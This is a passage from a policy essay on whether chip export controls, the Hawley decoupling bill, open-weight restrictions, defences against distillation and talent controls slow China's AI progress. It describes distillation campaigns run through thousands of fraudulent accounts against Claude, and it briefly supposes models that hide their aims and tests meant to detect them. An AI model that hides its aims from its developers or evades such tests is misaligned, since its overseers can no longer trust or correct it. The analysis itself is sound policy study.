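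Location checks can't stop a rival from renting chips remotely, because the chips stay where their owner says they are. To catch this, cloud companies would have to identify their customers and the customers' ultimate owners, as banks do. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register already requires Chinese buyers of H200s to screen their remote users, and the November rule directs data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers. Neither rule creates an independent inspectorate to check compliance.

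Some of the most useful checks need no new technology. An official who compared large orders with the electricity available to the buyer could have questioned the Bangkok shipments before most of them left. If the bureau had enough staff to check every order of more than a few thousand chips this way, it could probably make it very difficult for a rival to build a frontier-sized cluster from smuggled chips. It would still miss many smaller shipments, which would provide enough chips for cyberattacks, weapons research and experiments with new training methods.

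## Whether research, models and people can be kept from a rival

Chip controls leave a rival's researchers free to read American papers, download American models and hire people who have worked in American labs. In January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to block most of this. It is probably the broadest AI cut-off yet proposed in Congress.

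### The Hawley bill

The text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), contains four main prohibitions:

- From 180 days after the bill became law, nobody could import AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China.
- From the same date, nobody could export such technology to China or transfer it within the country.
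- Americans could not do AI research in China, or anywhere with a Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body, or with a Chinese citizen working for one. They could not send research information to these organisations or receive it from them.
- After a year, Americans could not own part of a Chinese AI company, or lend to it, if it assisted military-civil fusion or surveillance or had a part in human rights abuses.

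"Americans" here includes permanent residents, companies and universities. The definition of AI is so broad that it includes spreadsheets and ticket machines. Its last part covers any automated "system, software, or process that uses computation" to determine outcomes, aid decisions, collect data or interact with people.

A university or company that broke the research ban would face a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Offenders would also lose their federal licences, contracts and grants, and be barred from federal financial assistance for five years. The bill would add the offence to immigration law's list of aggravated felonies, so a permanent resident convicted of working on a paper with a former colleague in Shanghai could face deportation. Wilful breaches of the import and export bans would carry the export-control law's criminal penalties, which include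 up to 20 years in prison.

The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, where it stayed. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley gave his aim as "American economic superiority" and did not mention human extinction or loss of control. The bill makes no exception for safety research, so, read literally, it would forbid an American to work with Tsinghua University on a test for deceptive models.

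Within a fortnight, two Berkeley researchers set out the main criticisms in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025). They pointed out that the definition covers all software in existence. Chinese engineers have also contributed code to the free libraries that almost all AI work depends on, including PyTorch, which developers use to build neural networks, so an American company could hardly prove that it had imported none of their code. The export ban would be just as hard to obey, because an American who posted code online would apparently be exporting it whenever a Chinese university downloaded a copy.

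Gupta and Reddie also doubted that anyone could enforce the bill, because the Commerce and Justice departments have so few officials in technology centres such as San Francisco and Boston. They expected the ban to hurt American companies that run laboratories in China. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, for example, produced the Swin Transformer, a prize-winning image-recognition design that Microsoft owns.

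Their case is about American competitiveness, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may not mind if the bill slows American companies. But the argument for cutting off a rival depends on slowing the rival more than the leader. The bill would have to do that by restricting papers, models and people, each of which is hard to control for a different reason.

### Published research

Under the fundamental research exclusion, a university group can post a paper and its code online without an export licence, and a laboratory in Beijing can read both the same day. The exclusion rests on National Security Decision Directive 189, issued by President Reagan in 1985, under which the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires secrecy, the government is supposed to classify the work. But it can generally classify only information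 that it owns, produces or controls, which leaves out most research at private AI companies.

In practice, companies decide what a rival can read. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish little about how they train their best models, mainly to protect themselves from one another. This secrecy probably withholds more from China than any law on publication could, but it is limited because people change jobs and competitors can often guess a method once they know it works. Gupta and Reddie add that companies now turn new research into products within days, so a government would struggle to restrict the application of an idea without also restricting the research.

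The encryption cases of the 1990s suggest that American courts would resist a ban on papers. In the 1999 ruling that the court later withdrew, the judges objected that officials had too much discretion to refuse a licence to publish source code, and that courts had too little opportunity to review the refusals. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It returned the case to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

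Under these cases, the government may still restrict code for what it does when a computer runs it, if the restriction is narrow and the danger is real. A paper that explains a training method in English has a stronger claim to protection than a program does. A model's weights have a weaker claim than a program, since nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an author's ideas, and the encryption cases don't settle whether weights count as speech. A court might uphold an order against one paper with instructions for making a pathogen, but it would very likely strike down the Hawley bill's ban on sending China any "information relating to research" on AI.

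Even a lawful ban on American papers would leave Chinese researchers with each other's work. In his April 2026 testimony, Chan said a chip shortage had pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient designs. DeepSeek found a way to reduce the computation a model needs to identify which parts of a long text are relevant to each other, and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, adopted it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded that this open ecosystem lets China "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints", according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. Withholding American papers in 2015 might have delayed Chinese AI a good deal, but by 2026 much of the useful published work was Chinese.

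### Open-weight models

Open-weight models now move mostly from China to the United States. A joint investigation by two House committees found that American companies, from start-ups to the Fortune 500, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, November 2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One of them, an assistant for guests and hosts, handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything.

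The committees' chairmen compared US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. They think models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without recording where it came from. Their 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

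These measures might protect American companies from hidden flaws or a later rise in prices, but they would do very little to slow Chinese AI, since a developer loses no revenue when people stop using a free model. The chairmen also want an American open-weight programme to compete with the Chinese one. Chinese developers could download and study any strong models it released for the world to build on, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of denial.

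The larger problem for existential risk is that open weights spread dangerous abilities quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too good at hacking for general release. By September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had found that an open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company already on the Entity List, could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. Anthropic's decision to withhold its model kept this level of ability out of general circulation for about five months.

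American law can't recall Zhipu's model or stop Zhipu from releasing the next one, but China could block the next release. Chinese developers have begun to keep some of their best models private, and the committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced ones. Beijing may do this for commercial or military reasons, but it would also keep the models from terrorists. An agreement between the two governments not to allow the release of weights above some level of danger would therefore do what neither can do alone. It would require little trust, because everyone can see a public release within hours.

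### Distillation

American developers say that Chinese companies also copy their private models by distillation, a method companies commonly use to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made a similar allegation against Moonshot in September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

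Anthropic published much larger numbers that month. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the totals. They cover periods of different lengths, so daily averages make the companies easier to compare.

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
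| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Three American security agencies supported the accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies, described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound".

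The agencies and companies can count exchanges more easily than they can measure what a Chinese developer gained from them. A few thousand well-chosen answers might teach a model more than millions of routine ones. The efficient designs that Chan describes also show that Chinese companies do a lot of original work. Distillation probably helps them considerably, but the published figures do not establish a claim as strong as "the core".

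The American companies have mostly responded with technical defences. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that new measures had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. After a 90% cut, a campaign of Alibaba's size would collect as much data as 160,000 exchanges a day did before, and after a 99% cut, as much as 16,000 did. OpenAI and Anthropic also tightened their rules on using their models' outputs to train other models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026).

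It will be hard to judge from the effects of these defences how much Chinese developers depend on American models. If Chinese progress slowed in the months after October, that would suggest distillation had been important. But the remote-access rule, which took effect five weeks later, restricted the same companies' computing power and could also explain a slowdown.

The law has changed more slowly. In June, export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. A House committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject by May, according to Anthropic's *2028*. Anthropic also wants Congress to state plainly that distillation attacks are illegal. By mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026) in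 *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan bill of October 2026, would only create voluntary standards. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that the government's standards institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. George Whitesides, one of the bill's sponsors, gave a reason close to Amodei's, saying that each month of keeping rivals from copying American progress "is a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs".

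A legal ban could affect companies that have business to lose in the United States. It could punish American firms that knowingly resell access to a distiller and cut Alibaba off from American customers and suppliers. It would do much less to stop the use of text that has already left the developer's computers. Millions of people post a model's answers online or paste them into documents, and a Chinese company can buy collections of conversations with the model from third parties. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers these purchases harder to stop than direct access. An American court would also have to explain why a Chinese company may not train on Claude's answers when artists and newspapers are still suing American developers for training on their work.

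Chip controls may limit what a rival gains from distillation. Anthropic argues that distillation requires a minimum amount of computing power, so a developer short of chips can make less use of what it copies. A developer that trains on another model's answers also has to wait for someone else to build the stronger model, so distillation is more useful for following closely than for getting ahead. It is therefore less of a worry to someone who fears the first uncontrollable model more than later ones.

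### People

The movement of skilled people is the hardest channel to control without harming the country that imposes the controls. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, which followed authors at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. If the United States excluded these Chinese researchers, it would lose more than a third of its top AI scientists.

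Most leading Chinese researchers at American institutions have stayed. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment looked up 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025, after a trade war, a pandemic and several rounds of visa restrictions. But everyone in the sample was already established, so it provides little evidence about students who now decide never to come.

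China has also become much less dependent on people trained abroad. In a Carnegie sample of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, cited by EconoTimes, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Closing American universities to Chinese students in 2010 might have deprived DeepSeek of some of that quarter, but it would not have affected the researchers who never left China.

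Those who favour tighter restrictions can point to Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former software engineer at Google. From May 2022 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. Ding meanwhile founded a company in China and told potential investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology. Google did not discover this until December 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

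A ban on hiring Chinese citizens would have stopped Ding. Better monitoring of what employees copy might have stopped him too, and it would also catch thieves and spies of other nationalities. The case supports tighter security inside AI companies more than exclusion by nationality, since Google took over a year and a half to notice Ding, who was advertising his plans to investors. It also shows that secrecy is a limited substitute for chip controls, because plans for a supercomputer are less useful to someone who can't obtain the chips.

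Both governments restricted people's movements in 2025 and 2026. A 2020 proclamation already let American officials refuse visas to Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Within three months President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. That September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use to enter the country. The fee applies to every nationality, so it raises costs for American AI companies but does little to restrict China.

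China has been trying to keep its experts at home. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or that American authorities would detain them. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

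In March 2026 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference announced that they could not accept papers from institutions on American sanctions lists. They narrowed the rule within days, after Chinese scientific bodies objected. Organisers who are unsure what the law permits have good reason to exclude more people than it requires. The June order had a similar effect on a larger scale when it led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

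### What separation costs

The best evidence on the harm a cutoff would do comes from *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues. It uses scientists' CVs and publications from across science and engineering to study the effects of rising tension between the United States and China after 2016. Its difference-in-differences design compares changes over time in a group exposed to that tension with changes in a similar, unexposed group.

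Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American PhD programme, and those who attended became 4% less likely to stay in the United States afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Scientists in China cited American work much less, but their average productivity did not measurably fall. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2 to 6% less productive.

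This finding counts against trying to slow China by restricting research, because the measurable loss of output fell on the United States, the country the restrictions are supposed to favour. The study's design can support a causal conclusion if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. However, it measured the effect of a hostile climate, not a legal ban, and it covered all of science over a few years before the chip controls. A complete ban might hurt Chinese AI more than the hostile climate did, but it would presumably also hurt American AI more.

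In the earlier worked example, the rival is 18 months from a dangerous capability and the leader is 12. Suppose a research cut-off slows the rival's progress by a tenth, so it needs 20 months. If the leader loses nothing, its slack rises from 6 months to 8. If the leader also slows by a tenth, it needs 13.3 months and its slack is 6.7 months, so two thirds of the gain is lost. If only the leader slows, its slack falls to 4.7 months. In that case the leader would at least reach the dangerous capability later, but its safety researchers would probably have slowed down too.

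Ruixue Jia, Molly Roberts and colleagues (2024) found something similar in medicine and biology. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health investigated American scientists over undisclosed links to China. Jia and her co-authors compared scientists who had worked with Chinese partners to those who had worked with partners elsewhere. After the investigations began, the first group's research declined relative to the second's, particularly in citations. The comparison makes it reasonable to think the investigations caused the decline, though Chinese collaborators may have become less available for other reasons at the same time.

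A study of AI research itself provides weaker evidence of causation. Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues, in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), analysed about 5 million AI papers and 350,000 scientists. They matched papers with authors from both countries to similar papers with authors from only one of the two. The joint papers had more impact throughout the period they studied. But a matched comparison can't rule out that better researchers, or those with more promising projects, find foreign partners more easily. If so, a ban would reduce the impact of research by less than the gap suggests, because many of those researchers would do good work anyway.

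Few AI papers have authors at both American and Chinese institutions, by one recent count. Will Knight of WIRED found 141 among the 5,290 papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, or about 2.7%, compared with 134 of 4,497, or about 3.0%, the year before.

Gupta and Reddie give much higher figures. They write that 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while 10% of Chinese ones have an American co-author, and infer that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse. That does not follow, because every joint paper counts once for each country, and the percentages differ only because China publishes about twice as many papers. A ban would therefore remove a larger share of America's research than of China's. None of these counts measures how much either country would lose, since a researcher barred from working with a colleague in Beijing might find one in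 Toronto.

### Sharing safety research and withholding the rest

Someone who fears a reckless Chinese project should want its engineers to know how to detect deception in their models. But methods that make AI safer often make it more useful too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to earn better ratings, began largely as safety research. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from one more than 100 times its size that lacked the training. The method helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, and developers around the world adopted it.

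In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues considered whether cooperation in each area of research might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They found two areas that looked suitable: verification (ways to check what a developer is doing with its chips and models) and shared protocols (such as agreed procedures for handling incidents).

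Verification is a particularly good candidate for cooperation, because a method for confirming how much computing power went into a training run does not help anyone train a better model. Both governments would need such methods for any treaty, and each has more reason to trust a tool that its own engineers helped to design. Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, are harder to share safely. A test for signs that a model is hiding its aims reveals little, but a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain the dangerous knowledge. The results could also show a rival which American models are worth stealing.

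Training methods that make a model reliably follow its developers' intentions are the hardest case for deciding what to share. They would lower the chance that a Chinese developer loses control of its AI, but they would also make a Chinese military system more dependable. Someone who mainly fears an uncontrolled AI should usually want to share them, but not someone who mainly fears a Chinese army with reliable AI. Bucknall and his co-authors assess the risks of cooperation topic by topic, but their assessment can't settle which danger is greater.

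Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and argues that they will go best while the United States has a large lead. This lead would probably give American negotiators more influence. It is less obviously useful for scientific exchange, because each side needs something to offer and some experience with models powerful enough to misbehave.

Joint research meant for publication generally needs no export licence, so existing law allows more of this exchange than the political climate suggests. Visas, cautious university lawyers and company secrecy are bigger obstacles. Much of the most useful evidence about dangerous behaviour comes from models that companies have not released, so academics in either country can't obtain it.

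Companies could share part of that evidence without sharing the models. A developer that found its model hiding its aims could tell Chinese developers which warning signs to look for and which tests had missed them, while keeping the weights and the training method private. The Hawley bill would make it an offence to pass on that warning directly.

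## How far restrictions slow a rival's AI

Chinese developers had far less computing power than American ones in 2026, but their best models were only a few months behind. Critics of chip controls say the small gap proves the policy has failed, while supporters say there would be no gap without the controls.

### How many months behind

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far China lags the United States on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last date on which the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since that date. In May 2024, for example, a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

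CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimates how far a model lags behind American ones by finding an American model of equal ability and noting when it came out. To measure ability, it assumes that a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability *p*, where ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*, and estimates the abilities and difficulties from test results. CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model from the company formerly called Zhipu. The Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3* made a rougher estimate after Moonshot announced a much stronger model in July.

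| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results | The same model | About 2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3, announced in July 2026 | 3 to 5 months |

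DeepSeek and CAISI reached such different figures for the same model because they used different tests. On a well-known mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Scores on public tests can be inflated because a developer can tune a model to them, or because the questions may have been in its training data. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some private.

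How far Kimi K3 lags American models depends on the ability being measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found it well behind in hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. For someone worried about catastrophe, hacking ability matters more than skill at school mathematics.

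Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3%. Such figures can make models look closer than they are, because strong models all score near the top on easy tests. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves half of a set of tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93%, but if V4 Pro solves 99%, GPT-5.5 should lead by less than one percentage point.

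Counting in months also has a drawback, since the lag does not change on the day an American company releases a much stronger model, even though the gap in scores widens. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months and 8 index points. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points represent about 7 months of progress.

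Both measures also rely on release dates. A commenter in the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* pointed out that Anthropic had its Mythos model in February, two months before it gave anyone outside the company access. Moonshot probably released its April model within weeks of finishing it. The lag between finished models may therefore be longer than the lag between released ones, though Chinese companies have also begun to hold back some of their best work.

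A lag of 4 to 8 months fits most of this evidence, and it may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months in late November, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation. Tao cites a CNBC report that the same two factors could widen the lag through 2027.

### The gap in computing power

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Rhodium Group's projections to 2030 compare the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad.

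In Rhodium's first scenario, Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers. In the second, it strictly enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. Strict enforcement widens the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
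|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By 2030, China's computing power relative to America's depends at least as much on Chinese factories as on American policy. For every 100 units of American computing power, fast growth in Chinese production adds about 13 units to China's total under the transactional policy and 14 under strict enforcement. Under strict enforcement China would otherwise have only 6 units, so the increase more than triples its total. China's position therefore depends more on its own production when the United States is better at blocking foreign supply.

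Huawei can't produce much AI computing power yet. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 it will make chips with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch's range of uncertainty. An earlier analysis, which Anthropic cited in May, also gave 4% for 2026 and projected 2% for 2027. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which is less than a day and a half of Nvidia's estimated 2026 production.

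Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million AI chips it is expected to make in 2026 depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory that China can make in large quantities.

Chinese memory production is growing fast, but Nvidia's chips are also improving. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as China can produce in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Nvidia would therefore still produce about 99 times (11 × 9) as much computing power in 2028 as Huawei could with Chinese memory alone.

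Under these conditions, American sales make a large difference. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. That is plausible, since three million H200s have more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. CFR also claims that even if Huawei's production rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, which imply that a rise of about 26 times would match Nvidia's entire 2026 output.

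### Why a large gap in chips gives a small lag in models

Developers' effective computing power grows very quickly through more chips and better methods, so even a rival far behind soon reaches the leader's present level. If effective computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year in both countries, a rival with 1/*R* of the leader's reaches that level in ln *R* / ln *g* years. New computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, by Bogaart and colleagues' figures. The computation needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year, so *g* is roughly 7.5.

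The table applies this formula to Rhodium's gaps. The last column shows the results if the rival also cuts the computation it needs to a third by copying the leader's methods and training on the outputs of the leader's models.

| Gap in computing power | Lag without copying | Lag with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 months | None |
| 5 times | 10 months | 3 months |
| 7 times | 12 months | 5 months |
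| 12 times | 15 months | 8 months |
| 17 times | 17 months | 10 months |

With a sevenfold gap and some copying, the formula gives a lag of 5 months, close to what testers measured. This match shows that the formula is consistent with the measurements but doesn't prove it, because the threefold saving is a guess. The formula also assumes that both countries use the same share of their chips to develop new models, although American companies need many of theirs to serve customers.

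Doubling the gap adds only about 4 months to the lag. Strict enforcement in 2027 would therefore add about that much, which is less than either side of the debate tends to imply. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. On these assumptions, a 12-month lead would require a gap of about 7.5 times if copying stopped completely, or 22 times if it continued. A 24-month lead would require a gap of 56 times even without copying, far larger than any in Rhodium's scenarios.

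The threefold saving could come from several sources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might keep up. It argues that they are unlikely to invent better methods faster, because AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments. Scarcity has prompted efficient designs in China, but these narrow the gap only if American companies don't adopt them.

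Copying published or rumoured methods helps the follower more. A small academic team came close to reproducing the protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But someone who learns of a new method still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps making progress in the meantime.

Epoch considers distillation the best explanation of the three and guesses, with low confidence, that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of output, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's models. However, distilled models often do worse outside the tests they were tuned for, and developers who use distillation still have to do much of the trial-and-error training behind a model's reasoning.

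Smuggled chips also reduce the lag. By Epoch's central estimate, they made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Removing them would widen the gap in computing power by half, which by the formula would add about two and a half months to the lag. Rented chips probably reduce the lag by about as much.

The controls may also take time to have an effect. Chips that Chinese companies bought before each new rule still work, Huawei has been using up its stock of foreign memory chips, and a new model takes months to train. The largest American data centres are only now opening. If this explanation is right, Chinese companies will fall further behind in 2027 and 2028, as Ahmed and CNBC's sources expect. Tang Jie of Zhipu has already said the gap "may be" widening.

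### Whether controls backfire

Critics say chip controls make China self-reliant sooner, which weakens later restrictions. Triolo, in The Cairo Review, points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the entire chip supply chain inside China. Huang has warned about lost customers, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, suggests that Nvidia might not win them back even if Washington relaxed the rules.

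China's drive for self-reliance goes back at least to its 2014 chip fund and Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy launched in 2015, so the controls can't have caused it. But they may have helped it by sending customers to domestic chipmakers, as Graylin's contacts reported. Tao quotes an industry analyst, Ma Jihua, who thinks a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up that shift.

Chinese executives mostly describe the shortage as a burden. Anthropic cites several who fear falling further behind, and one at a large cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". He dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's self-sufficiency. These statements are useful because they go against Beijing's official line that controls are futile. But Anthropic chose them to support its own case, and executives who want to buy Nvidia's chips have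 a reason to stress how much they need them.

Chinese hardware is also becoming more usable. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If the claim is true, a Chinese company can train a large model without Nvidia, though probably at a higher cost. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will still prefer Western chips for at least a few years.

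Company-level research gives some support to one part of the backfire argument. Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, followed American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover. They lost about $130 billion in market value as their share prices fell, and their profits and employment also declined. This bears out Huang's warning that American companies lose business, and the customers they dropped presumably had to look for other suppliers. But the study covers many industries and does not measure how quickly Chinese chipmakers improved or how good Chinese AI models became.

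In the worst case for supporters of denial, strict enforcement guarantees fast growth in Chinese production and the transactional policy guarantees slow growth. Even then, in Rhodium's scenarios, the gap in 2030 is 5 times under either policy, and strict enforcement produces a much larger gap in 2027. Up to 2030, a backfire could therefore cancel the benefit of enforcement but probably not reverse it. After 2030 the critics' case is stronger, because China would own factories that nobody could shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years should worry much less about a backfire than someone who expects it in fifteen.

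### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. They began in October 2022, less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the present boom. Epoch's index starts in January 2023, so it doesn't cover any period before the controls. There is also no similar country with equally strong developers and free access to chips to compare China with.

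Mistral, a French company that could buy any chip it could afford, offers a crude comparison with Chinese developers. Its Medium 3 model scored about 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025, a week after Alibaba released a Qwen model that scored about 139. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and one company is a poor stand-in for a country, but the example suggests that access to chips is not enough to keep a developer near the frontier. Developers also need money, and Anthropic itself says that Chinese companies lack the revenue and capital to match American spending on computing power. Even without controls, they might have bought far fewer chips than American companies did.

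Based on the formula, if free trade had produced a gap of 3 times instead of 7, Chinese models would have been roughly 5 months closer, which could have erased the lag. If Chinese companies had lacked the money to narrow the gap below 6 times, they would have gained less than a month. The measured lag fits both cases, so it doesn't show whether the controls have worked.

Future studies could estimate the effects of individual rules somewhat better. Some Chinese developers relied heavily on rented foreign chips before November 2026, and others did not. If the heavy renters fall behind the others in 2027, the remote-access rule will be a likely cause. But companies choose how they obtain chips, so the ones that rented abroad may differ in other ways.

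### If AI does the research

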